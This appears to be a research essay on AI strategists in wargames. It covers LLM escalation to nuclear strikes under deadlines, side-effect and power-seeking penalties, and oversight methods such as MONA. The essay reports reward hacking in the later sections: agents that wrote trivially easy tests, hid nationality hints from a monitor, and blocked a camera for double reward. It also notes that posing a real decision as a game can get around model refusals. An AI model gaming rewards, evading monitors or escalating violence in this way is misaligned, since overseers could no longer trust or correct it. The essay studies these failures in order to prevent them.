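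Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may make capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules are a simpler explanation. A side that conceded lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much, and the main benefit of conceding was lighter military losses. A player could end the game by surrendering, but the two sides could not sign a settlement. The published rules also deduct no points for dead civilians or ruined cities, so sparing civilians and cities did not improve a leader's score.

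In 18 of the 21 games, the software at some point replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one, to represent an accident or an unauthorized attack. Only the affected model knew this had happened. It was prompted to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did so explicitly. A cease-fire would be fragile if neither side ever admitted that a shot was a mistake, and the joint commissions that Fortna studied exist partly to sort out incidents like these.

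### Seeing a danger and acting on it

Payne's records show that a model can identify a possible flaw in its own reasoning and still act aggressively. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened the enemy's cities on the same turn. In a scenario about the survival of its government, GPT-5.2 wrote that existential language and time pressure might bias it toward the worst interpretation, but it still escalated to nuclear strikes.

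In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. It recognized that its opponents were exploiting its restraint, but continued to hold back and lost. (What a model writes before a choice need not be what produced the choice. Payne made the models write their assessments first and fed these into the decision, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.)

The models gave some weight to the future. In one game, Claude argued that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve," and then ordered a campaign of nuclear strikes. This argument is Schelling's view of reputation, and the scenario practically supplied it, with a warning to the declining power that retreat would set off challenges around the world. None of the scenarios mentioned governing the disputed land afterward, and the models had little reason to raise the subject.

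A model's plan can therefore stay short-sighted even when the model takes the years after a war into account, because it may use them only as reasons to fight harder now.

### How much the deadline explains

The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. The games without deadlines were about keeping allies loyal or a rising power challenging a declining one. Those with deadlines were about the mineral deposits, a military standoff, a foreign plot to overthrow the government and an enemy apparently about to launch a nuclear attack. According to the prompt for the last scenario, success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could finish preparing. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario.

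*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shows that wording about the stakes can alone change how often a model chooses nuclear options. Adding phrases about existential stakes and a high payload raised the rate at which DeepSeek chose nuclear threats or nuclear use from about 16 percent to 24 percent. Claude's rate rose from 9.6 to 10.7 percent, which may be chance.

Existential language can't explain all of GPT-5.2's escalation, since the model also reached at least 450 in the mineral contest and the standoff, neither of which threatened either side with destruction. Payne mentions that in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the software did not enforce the deadline, GPT-5.2 backed away from escalation even though the prompt said its survival depended on striking first. Those rounds would be close to a fair comparison, but he gives no figures for them and doesn't include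 them in his list of open-ended games.

The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three with deadlines. If its three wins had fallen at random among the six games, there would have been a 1 in 20 chance that all three were deadline games. This suggests that deadlines may have affected the outcomes, but the six games also differed in their scenarios.

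Last-minute desperation can explain only some of the deadline games. Six of the twelve ended in a knockout more than two turns before the deadline. In the first-strike scenario, GPT-5.2 reached an all-out nuclear attack on turn 5 of a possible 15, and Gemini did so on turn 4. The warning that the enemy was about to launch explains those attacks better than a deadline at least ten turns away.

GPT-5.2 never chose an all-out nuclear attack (1,000). The accident rule raised its choice to that level in two games, once from a final warning (950) and once from an expanded nuclear campaign (725). The rule could raise an action by at most three steps, and the jump from 725 used all three. Gemini chose its attack deliberately. Chance partly explains GPT-5.2's two exchanges, which limits what they show about how a deadline affects a model's judgment.

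### A known last round

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a much simpler experiment that isolates the effect of the stated horizon. In each period, two copies of a model choose whether to attack or do nothing. The best outcome for each copy is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by neither attacking, then both attacking, and finally doing nothing while the other attacks. The game ends as soon as either side attacks.

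Chupilkin ran 80 games in each of two versions, 20 with each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini). Every game could last at most ten periods. In one version he told the models only that the number of periods was unknown, and in the other he told them it was exactly ten. War broke out in 65 percent of the games with an unknown end and in every game with a known one.

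In the second version, the models' written reasons followed the backward induction of the chain-store game, but the models didn't follow it all the way. Strict backward induction would have them attack in the first period, and on average 1.7 peaceful periods passed before a war. When the end was unknown, the wars that did occur came almost immediately. Knowing when the game would end may have led some pairs to break a peace they had kept for a while and would otherwise have continued.

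Only the stated length differed between the two versions, so the result is better evidence about deadlines than Payne's. The game is also less like a real war, because an attack ends it, the players face no consequences afterward, and the worst outcome comes from trusting the other side. Still, one sentence about the game's length was enough to remove all the peaceful outcomes, and many real instructions contain an end date.

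### Why this is not trained myopia

Payne used the same version of each model in games with and without a deadline, so the horizon each model had learned in training was the same in both. GPT-5.2's behavior changed because the scenario and the rules changed. A model trained to ignore everything after a victory would presumably have ignored it in both kinds of game.

Taking desperate risks on the last turn was also a reasonable way to play the game as Payne had set it up, because the side holding less territory at the end lost, and a nuclear strike on that turn could have no later consequences in the game. A patient human who wanted to win might have done the same. If there is a mistake, it is treating such a game as a guide to what a government should do.

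Training could still have caused the sensitivity itself. A model that has done thousands of scored exercises with a clear finish may have learned to act as if nothing counts after any stated finish. Neither Payne's experiment nor Chupilkin's can test this, because neither varied the training.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that human raters prefer, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. He thinks this training raises the threshold for escalation without forbidding it, and that a deadline can push the model over the threshold. Raters typically judge one answer or a short conversation, so this is a kind of reinforcement learning on short tasks. If Payne is right, it made the model more cautious, so training on short tasks doesn't always produce aggressive advice.

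Further training a language model on a combat simulator's score would reward plan A over plan B, however much the model had read about Iraq. To measure the effect, researchers could train one of two copies of a model on short simulated battles, then ask both to plan the same campaign with no end date. Any consistent difference would come from the training. They could then add a deadline to see how much it changes each copy's advice. In every case they should ask separately what the country would look like a year after the victory. If a copy had switched to plan A but answered this question well, it would still be able to predict the aftermath but would no longer be using that ability to choose a plan.

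### Off-ramps until someone had to win

Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected their own models to escalate, but they did not. In League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.

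In the third version, the researchers instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from a strong disposition in the models. They ran each version only a few times, which they say is too few to settle the question. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because his models got their goals from the scenario and picked their moves from a menu.

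Some of Payne's transcripts fit this explanation. In one, Claude justified a threat against the enemy's cities by citing an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. A goal such as "resolve the dispute on your terms" can have much the same effect as a deadline, since both make compromise count as failure.

The scoring of peace matters as much as the goal. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy contest between pairs of models, players accepted only 1 of 14 peace offers. Peace ended the match and gave each side 1 point, while a win was worth 3. Suppose that losing earns nothing and that every match without a peace produces a winner. If one side wins with probability *p*, both sides gain from peace only if

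$$3p < 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 3(1-p) < 1$$

No value of *p* satisfies both conditions, so two players who judged their chances correctly would never both want to stop. In Fearon's account of bargaining, war leaves less to divide, but here a decisive match awards 3 points in total and a peace only 2, so fighting on creates an extra point. The contest is therefore a weak test of whether the models can recognize a good settlement.

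Players also accepted only 3 of 46 cease-fires. A cautious human would also hesitate to accept the terms, which banned conventional attacks for three turns but allowed either side to launch a nuclear bomb at extra cost.

Wargames with different rules end differently. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, describes AI simulations that usually resulted in stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining amid severe damage, and rarely in decisive victories. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, every game between different models produced a winner. To study how models end wars, an experimenter has to build a game in which a war can end without a winner.

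### What the models have read

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for the cause in the training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer works explain how to stop a nuclear war after limited use, or how a government might tolerate defeat to avoid general nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and officials mostly express their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would therefore get a distorted picture of how leaders decide. According to VICE's *Could AI Trigger a Nuclear War?*, Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, one of Rivera's co-authors, has found in her own wargames that models can escalate a crisis but seem to have no concept of de-escalation.

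This explanation is plausible, and the training text probably affects which options a model considers. But it doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.2 held back in one game and escalated in another, or why League and Dawson's players changed course when Red received a new objective, since the training text was the same each time. Both explanations could be partly right if the text supplies many arguments for escalation and the goal determines whether the model uses them.

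Panda and Reddie also read Payne as suggesting that human feedback makes models more likely to escalate, but Payne hypothesizes that it restrains them. The difference matters for anyone deciding what to change in training.

The gap in the literature may be smaller for occupations than for nuclear war. There is no history of a war between nuclear powers fought to the end, but historians and official investigators have written at length about the failures in Iraq, so a model asked about the aftermath of an invasion has plenty to draw on.

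A language model may draw on history too literally. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, League and Dawson found that the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history this way might predict looting and a dissolved army after every invasion, even in a country whose police had stayed at their posts, because that is what happened in Baghdad. Staff could check for this by changing one fact, such as whether the defeated army is still in its barracks, and seeing whether the forecast changes.

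### From playing a leader to advising one

Models treat playing a game differently from giving advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the experiment engaged with the same decision as a move in an academic game. In that game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys the opponent and wins. Results from such games could therefore overstate how readily a model would recommend a strike to a minister. They could also matter a good deal if staff present a real decision as a game to get around the refusals.

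Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever replace human players in professional wargames. She says these games have rarely used models as independent players outside experiments. She argues that models try to achieve the goals they are given, while people also consider survival and the stability of the wider order. This is an opinion piece without an experiment. League and Dawson's first two versions count somewhat against her argument, since their models avoided war when nobody had given them a goal, but it does describe what happened in the third version.

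Intelligence agencies now take part in those experiments. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes open-ended games in which people played alongside or against characters run by language models. The first jointly designed game took place in April 2025. The aim was to learn how people and AI might work together, which is still a more limited use than letting a game choose a campaign plan.

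Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and argue that systems able to influence large decisions need more research into their safety and how they reach their answers. They classify games separately by how much freedom the players have and how much freedom the adjudicator, whoever decides the results of a move, has. Payne's game restricted both. For an occupation, the adjudicator's freedom may matter more than the player's, because fixed rules seldom cover what happens when a garrison disbands the local police. If a language model adjudicates, its knowledge of history affects how the simulated country responds as well as the advice, and an error in that knowledge could make a bad plan look successful.

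A government that wanted to use such games in planning could first require a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use. Regulators already require safety cases for nuclear power stations. For an AI strategist, the safety case would have to show at least that the recommended plan doesn't change when an arbitrary end date appears in the instructions, or that the change reflects a real reason to hurry. It would also have to apply to the exact version of the model in use, because the supplier could update the model in the middle of a war. League and Dawson want researchers to keep one version fixed during a study because suppliers update their models with little regard for experiments.

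## Adding the aftermath to training, and reasons to leave it out

Designers who find that a strategist ignores the aftermath can change its training or restrict its choices. They can keep the simulated war running into the occupation, or stop at victory but score the condition of the captured country. They can penalize the agent for destroying options the government may want later, or let political leaders rule out some plans before the agent starts its search. With the right information, any of these changes could lead the agent to choose plan B over plan A. But there are reasons to reject all of them and keep a military adviser's horizon short.

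### Running the war past victory

Britain's Peace Support Operations Model (PSOM), which the defence ministry's research laboratory developed, already simulates much of what the combat tools leave out. Its military units can attack, protect residents, deliver aid or build infrastructure. The model's main outputs are security, which is how safe each group of residents feels, and consent, which is how willingly the group accepts each faction's rule. Factions recruit according to the level of consent in an area. A setting called the memory coefficient determines how long residents remember good and bad treatment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD scientists help shape Afghanistan operations* reports that a team took the model to Kabul, where planners at a NATO headquarters used it in a stabilization study.

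Benjamin Marlin's thesis *Ascertaining Validity in the Abstract Realm of PMESII Simulation Models* (2009) tested PSOM with more than 75,000 runs of an Iraq scenario. (PMESII stands for political, military, economic, social, information and infrastructure.) The factors that mattered most in the model resembled those that mattered in real operations at the time. Marlin recommended PSOM for training senior staff and developing plans, but thought it needed more work before being used for large-scale analysis. Without human players, it could not represent the uncertainties of irregular war well or produce a range of outcomes.

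Those weaknesses matter more for training an agent than for running a staff exercise. *The Peace Support Operations Model* (Gaffney and Hanley, 2010) describes PSOM as a "human-in-the-loop" wargame, in which people make decisions for the factions as it runs. A learning agent may need millions of steps, so programmers would have to replace those people with scripts. PSOM has a random mode, but it changes consent so little that one run usually shows the result. An agent trained on such a predictable population could learn to rely on reactions that real people would show only some of the time.

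The model also needs a lot of data. Users enter three numbers per map square for each faction and each of 15 goods and services, such as water, schooling and internal order. With five factions and 144 squares, that comes to 32,400 numbers. Many can be zero, but someone planning an invasion would have to guess many of the others.

*A Human-Centered C2 Assessment of Model and Simulation Enhanced Planning Tools* (Hansberger, Spain and Schreiber, 2014) describes a two-week exercise with COMPOEX, the Pentagon planning tool that linked political, economic and social simulations. In the exercise, 25 experienced military and civilian participants used the tool to plan for Afghanistan. Its builders had put about 745 working hours into the Afghan models, including 145 hours of advice from people who knew the region. The participants tried 592 actions in the second week. They thought the models were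 much better for exploring the situation than for predicting it, and rated the models' predictive value at about the middle of a seven-point scale. They also gave the plan low marks for its ability to allow for competing theories of the conflict.

During the exercise, the participants' understanding of Afghanistan became more like an expert's, although Hansberger and colleagues did not have full experimental controls. Nobody in the exercise checked whether the simulated Afghanistan behaved like the real one. A human planner can use such a simulation to think through a problem and disregard a strange result, but an agent trained on it would treat that result as a fact about the world and exploit it if doing so raised the reward.

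The wider record is discouraging. RAND (2014) found that modeling and analysis in Iraq and Afghanistan had often helped with tactics, logistics and protecting troops, but it found little evidence of success in strategic analysis or campaign assessment. It warned against buying more tools for campaign assessment without rethinking the theory behind them. DARPA, the agency behind COMPOEX, later tried to test the methods themselves. C4ISRNET's *DARPA seeks more accurate social science* (2017) describes a program in which one group of researchers built artificial societies with secret causal rules and another group tried to discover the rules. Such a test can show whether a method finds the causes built into an artificial society, but not whether those causes also operate in an occupied one.

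### Learning from a result that arrives years later

Even with a good model, the agent would have to learn which of its orders caused an insurgency that broke out a year later. REINFORCE, an algorithm that waits until the end of an episode to update the agent, makes each order more or less likely according to all the rewards that followed it. An order to shell a bridge on the tenth day would therefore get credit or blame for eight years of elections, droughts and decisions by neighboring governments, most of which had nothing to do with the bridge. Averaging out the influence of these unrelated events can take a very large number of runs.

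In the two-plan example with *L* = 1, about 100 complete runs of each plan would normally show that B is better. If unrelated events during the occupation added random noise with a standard deviation of 3, or three times the value of a victory, the comparison would take about 2,000 runs of each plan. Training is harder than comparing two complete plans, because an agent that gives hourly orders in a sixty-day campaign has to learn how each of 1,440 decisions affected the score. Steeper discounting would reduce the noise, but it would also remove most of the insurgency from the score.

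Another difficulty arises if the agent has to run the occupation as well as the war, because a beginner may provoke an insurgency after every victory, however it won. With *L* = 1, plan A would then be worth 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 and plan B would be worth 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15, so the agent would learn to choose A. By the time it became a competent occupier, it might no longer try B often enough to discover that B was now the better plan. Designers could avoid this by giving the occupation to a competent script until the agent had learned to fight.

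### Scoring the country at the moment of victory

A designer can avoid simulating years of occupation by ending the episode at victory and scoring the condition of the country instead of awarding a flat +1. Experts could check whether the ministries still function, whether the police have stayed at their posts and how many armed men have gone home unpaid. If they deduct 0.60 for a typical plan A victory and 0.20 for a typical plan B victory, plan A is worth 0.26 and plan B 0.53, the same as in a full simulation with *L* = 1.

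Experts can't judge millions of simulated endings, so the designers would probably train a second program to predict the experts' scores. That program will make mistakes, and the agent will tend to find endings that the program overrates. Suppose plan A comes in 50 versions that all deserve a deduction of 0.60, and the program's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15. On average, the lowest predicted deduction among those versions will be only about 0.26. The version that receives it would score 0.57 and beat a single version of plan B at 0.53. If B also came in 50 versions, its best score would rise too and B would stay ahead, so the danger is greatest when the harmful approach can be carried out in more ways than the alternative.

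### Body counts and hamlet ratings

American commanders in Vietnam had a similar problem with human subordinates. The Army's emphasis on enemy dead encouraged units to inflate the count. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed fellow generals who had served in Vietnam and reported in *The War Managers* (1977) that 61 percent of those who replied thought body counts were often inflated.

False reporting was only part of the problem. In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons. The Army's inspector general later estimated that the operation had killed 5,000 to 7,000 civilians. A simulator can prevent false reports because the software counts the dead itself, but an agent can still cause deaths that bring the war no closer to an acceptable end.

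The Hamlet Evaluation System was supposed to measure something closer to the aftermath. From 1967, American advisers used a monthly worksheet on security and development to grade each hamlet from A to E, or V if the Viet Cong controlled it. The advisers were therefore grading the progress of districts they were supposed to improve. In late 1968, the Accelerated Pacification Campaign set out to raise about 1,000 contested hamlets to at least a C within three months, and officials spread their forces thinly to do it. The grades rose, but a hamlet could get a C without becoming able to defend itself once the troops moved on.

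A later version of the system produced the rounded scores in Dell and Querubin's bombing study. In that version, advisers no longer chose the grade and did not know how the computer weighted their answers. The scores were good enough to support careful research decades later. Hiding the formula probably helped because no adviser could test thousands of different answers to see which raised the grade. A learning agent can run those tests, so secret weights would not protect the score for long.

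Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) summarizes the RAND analyst Ben Connable's criticism that assessments of counterinsurgency campaigns rely too heavily on aggregated numbers. Average consent might rise across an occupied country while one province prepares to revolt. Designers could score the agent separately on each province and count the worst score heavily, but the agent would then have an incentive to neglect provinces that were bad but not the worst.

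### Keeping later options open

Indicators of a good peace are hard to choose in advance, so some researchers have tried to make agents cautious without listing every kind of damage. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), for example, a robot had to clear a white block out of the way. A short-sighted planner put the block on a blue region that the next task needed, so the robot had to move it again. A planner that estimated the cost of future tasks had the robot do a little extra work at first to put the block somewhere harmless.

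Victoria Krakovna and colleagues turned this idea into a reward in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). When the present task ends in state $s_T$, the agent gets an additional reward:

$$r_{aux}(s_T) = \beta \sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s_T)$$

*F(i)* is the probability that somebody will ask for task *i* next. $V_i^*(s_T)$ is how well the best possible agent could then do it, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already complete). The designers choose β, the weight on future tasks. An agent that smashes a vase on the way to its goal loses reward for every later task that needs the vase.

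For an occupation, the tasks might include restoring the water supply within a month, policing the capital with local officers and withdrawing half the troops within a year. Suppose 40 percent of them remain possible after a victory by plan A and 80 percent after a victory by plan B. Leaving aside what a defeat makes possible, the plans are worth

$$A = 0.80 + 0.36\beta, \qquad B = 0.70 + 0.68\beta$$

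The agent chooses B once β exceeds about 0.31. The designers would have to know which tasks the government will want and model whether each is still possible, but they would not have to predict an insurgency. If most of the tasks they listed were further battles, the agent would preserve its ability to fight them.

An agent rewarded for keeping every option open may also try to stop other people from removing one. In a small test world, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, and the agent can take the sushi off the belt to preserve it for future tasks. In an occupied country, such an agent might oppose an election or the sale of a state-owned mine. Krakovna and colleagues prevented interference in the sushi test by rewarding the agent only for future tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing. Their method avoids interference in worlds without chance events,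 and they left random worlds for later research. When they used a neural network to estimate the future rewards, the agent avoided side effects less reliably. In a war, nobody can observe what would have happened if the army had stayed at home, so the comparison would depend on another simulation.

Attainable utility preservation, which *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment:

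$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Here ∅ means doing nothing, and $Q_i$ is how well the agent could pursue an unrelated goal *i* after the action. The size of the penalty depends on λ. The vertical bars make the penalty apply to gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from gathering power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents in small grid worlds avoided side effects even when the unrelated goals were random.

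In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested this approach on four tasks in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die and a careless agent can easily disrupt them. They found, rather to their surprise, that preserving an agent's ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects. The agents still completed their tasks, with modest extra effort. This result is encouraging for designers who can't list everything a future government might value, but the method can protect institutions such as ministries only if the simulator includes them.

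War poses a harder problem for this method because victory itself changes almost everything the winner can do. Let plan A carry a total penalty of λ and plan B a penalty of 0.8λ, and let not fighting score 0. The agent chooses B only if λ is between 0.5 and about 0.88. Below that range it chooses A, and above it the agent refuses to fight. If B's penalty is 0.9λ, no value of λ works, and the agent switches straight from A to refusing. (Refusing to fight may sometimes be the best advice, but this penalty would not be a good reason for it.)

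*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts during operation, and gives formal guarantees on how often the agent violates a limit. This adjustment would help where violations show up quickly and often, but an army might learn only after several years, and from a single war, that it had been too destructive.

### Letting political leaders set the limits

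The remedy closest to existing practice is for political leaders to define an acceptable end state and forbid certain methods, then let the agent find the surest way to win within those limits. Armies already work with restricted target lists and rules of engagement. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) discusses the equivalent for AI agents, a "safe envelope" that the agent may not leave. It calls the approach sensible but warns that it suits fairly well-understood settings, where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to reach any given outcome. In a capital city, there are many ways to reach the same outcome. If leaders forbid shelling the ministries, the agent may cut off their power and water instead, and the civil servants will still go home.

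Instead of restricting the agent's methods, leaders could tell it to accept no more than a 30 percent overall chance of an insurgency. Plan A leads to an insurgency 54 percent of the time and plan B 17 percent. If the limit applies on average, the agent can still use A by choosing between the plans at random. Choosing A in 35 percent of wars gives an average chance of 30 percent and a higher victory score than B alone. Standard methods for learning under constraints can produce mixtures like this. To rule out A, the leaders would need to apply the limit to every plan separately, and they would still need someone to estimate each plan's chance of causing an insurgency.

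The limits are also only as good as the leaders' judgment. In September 1950, the United States was fighting to restore South Korea. After the landing at Inchon succeeded, President Truman approved an advance into the North, and the war aim expanded to unifying the peninsula. China entered the war within weeks, and the fighting lasted until 1953. An agent that faithfully pursued the new end state would have helped carry out the mistake.

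The table compares what each remedy needs in order to choose plan B, with *L* = 1 wherever the cost of an insurgency matters.

| Remedy | Information it needs | When the agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue into the occupation | How each way of winning affects the population | The simulator puts the chance of an insurgency after A above 30 percent (and after B at 20) |
| Score the captured country | A judgment of its prospects on the day of victory | The deduction is above 0.30 for A (and 0.20 for B) |
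| Future-task reward | The government's likely later tasks, and whether each is still possible | β is above 0.31 |
| Attainable utility preservation | How much each plan changes what the agent can do | λ is in a range that may be narrow or empty |
| Leaders' limits | A limit, and an estimate of which plans break it | Each plan must stay under a limit between 17 and 54 percent |

Most of these conditions don't require much precision. The true chance of an insurgency after a victory by A is 60 percent, so a simulator could underestimate it by almost half and the agent would still choose B.

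### Should soldiers leave the peace to politicians?

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) gives the best-known argument for military advisers who look no further than victory. Huntington thought that elected leaders should decide what a war is for, and that officers should stay out of politics but have wide freedom to decide how to fight. He expected this division to keep the army both obedient and competent. An AI strategist that recommends the surest victory fits it well. One trained to prefer a certain kind of peace would bring a political judgment into every plan, and voters could not easily see or remove it.

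Clausewitz denied that anyone could judge a major war plan on purely military grounds. He thought politics should shape the plan itself, since fighting has its own methods but gets its purpose from policy. The choice between plans A and B supports him, because it helps determine whether the government will face an insurgency.

Eliot Cohen, an American scholar of strategy, developed a similar view in *Supreme Command* (2002). He studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their generals closely about military details and sometimes overruled them. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue", because both sides speak frankly but the politician decides. All four leaders won their wars, so their cases can't show how often such questioning does harm. Hitler also interfered in military details, and the results were disastrous for his own army.

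Huntington's concern about legitimacy is still a good reason not to hide a political preference inside the agent. A staff could have the agent produce a range of plans and show the leaders each plan's chance of victory and expected aftermath. The leaders would then decide whether a quieter occupation was worth a chance of victory five percentage points lower. They can make that choice only if the agent hasn't already discarded plan B. An agent that searches only for victory may return ten slight variations of plan A, so its designers would have to require plans that differ in their targets, force size and treatment of the defeated army.

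### Are political forecasts too poor to train on?

Every remedy that aims at a particular kind of peace relies on a forecast of what follows the war. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) gives reason to doubt that anyone can make one reliably. Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Some people in his later forecasting tournaments predicted world events much better, but most of the questions covered a year or less.

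Expertise can improve some longer forecasts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that covered up to 25 years. Specialists beat other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Insurgencies may be more like border changes, since both depend on which groups will fight each other.

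AI systems have improved quickly at short-range forecasting. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (lower is better). In October 2025, the institute reported scores of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for a group of exceptionally accurate human forecasters, and projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Newer models may already have done so. But ForecastBench is too new to have scored forecasts of what a country will be like eight years after an invasion. Testing models on past wars doesn't solve this, because their training data includes how those wars turned out.

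A poor forecast can still help to choose between two plans. Suppose the true risk of an insurgency is 60 percent after plan A and 20 percent after plan B. A forecaster that knows 40 percent of such victories lead to an insurgency, but can see only a quarter of the difference between the plans, would put the risks at 45 and 35 percent. With *L* = 1, plan A would be worth 0.395 and plan B about 0.403, so the forecaster would still choose B, though barely. If *L* were 0.5, it would have to see slightly more than half of the difference to choose B. Leaving the aftermath out of the score amounts to assuming that the difference doesn't matter.

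Armies also train and plan with combat forecasts that have been badly wrong. According to *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert*, the US Third Army forecast as many as 20,000 American casualties in the first five days of fighting against Iraq. In the whole 1991 war, fewer than 150 Americans died in combat and fewer than 500 were wounded. In *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), Davis and Blumenthal complained that the Pentagon was coming to depend on combat models while paying far too little attention to their validity. If poor forecasts disqualified a model from use in training, many combat simulators would be ruled out too.

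That comparison doesn't make political forecasts safe to train on. People who use a weak forecast to compare two plans risk one bad choice, but an agent that optimizes against the same forecast millions of times will find and exploit its errors, as the 50 versions of plan A illustrate. Tetlock's findings are therefore a stronger argument against using forecasts as an automatic reward than against letting people consult them when judging a plan.

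### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

Extending an agent's horizon can also make it harder to supervise. An agent that plans over years of simulated occupation may find strategies that no official understands, and some of them may work by corrupting the score. If it is rewarded when police record fewer attacks, it could close police posts early in the occupation and receive higher rewards for years. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, because no single step earns the undeserved reward.

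Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), gives the agent a horizon of one step. The agent chooses the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer considers how useful the action is likely to be in the future and gives the approval at once, without waiting for the result. The agent then has no training incentive to set up a trick that pays off three steps later, because no later reward counts toward the present action.

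Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, giving the ordinary and the MONA agents exactly the same feedback:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. MONA scored lower on the training reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the model had not seen.
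- A language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loans from its summaries. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. The ordinary agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to catch. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent could without using nationality.
- An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. With a long horizon, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for twice the reward. With a horizon of one step and good approval, it pushed in one box as intended.

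In the grid experiment, the researchers also tested poor foresight by adding random errors to the approval. The agent then sometimes needed a horizon of several steps to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a horizon at which it avoided the trick. All three tasks were small, two had only two steps, and the researchers designed them to make cheating possible. The results show that the method can work, but not how well it would work in a campaign with thousands of orders.

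MONA separates two horizons that the argument for short training treats as one. The agent looks one step ahead, while the overseer can look ahead as far as they like. Suppose the agent must choose between shelling the capital and encircling it. An overseer who expects the first eight years after the war to matter could give shelling an approval of 0.26 and encirclement 0.53. The agent would choose encirclement, although it has a discount factor of zero and has never trained in an occupied city. The need for oversight is therefore a reason to keep the agent's own horizon short, but it doesn't require leaving the aftermath out of the reward.

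The remaining protection depends on how the overseer judges each order. Running the order through a simulated occupation and using the result as the approval could weaken that protection. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan task, letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job and scoring the outcome. The agent learned to pass hints about nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. They recommend that overseers usually predict how useful an action will be without seeing what it leads to. Officials could presumably still study PSOM or the history of Iraq beforehand, as long as the agent's own simulated results did not determine its approval.

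The designers must also decide how much of a campaign counts as one step. The method doesn't prevent harm from a single action that looks good but turns out badly, and an entire campaign plan submitted for approval would be one very large action. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They also describe a compromise in which the agent optimizes over a fixed number of steps and the overseer judges the resulting position. A strategist could then plan three days of fighting on its own, and a panel of officers, diplomats and engineers could judge whether the position at the end was good for the country as well as for the army.

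With this method, the agent would seldom learn a brilliant plan that its overseers could not recognize as good, such as the move by the program AlphaGo that top Go players first took for a mistake. The agent would also still have an incentive to make its orders look better to the panel than they are. In early 2025, the researchers thought the method was probably unnecessary for existing systems.

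The panel's instructions matter at least as much as the algorithm. Officers told to approve whatever makes victory most likely would score plan A higher, and so would a panel of diplomats that expected the population to welcome the invasion. In either case, a MONA agent would learn to recommend plan A.
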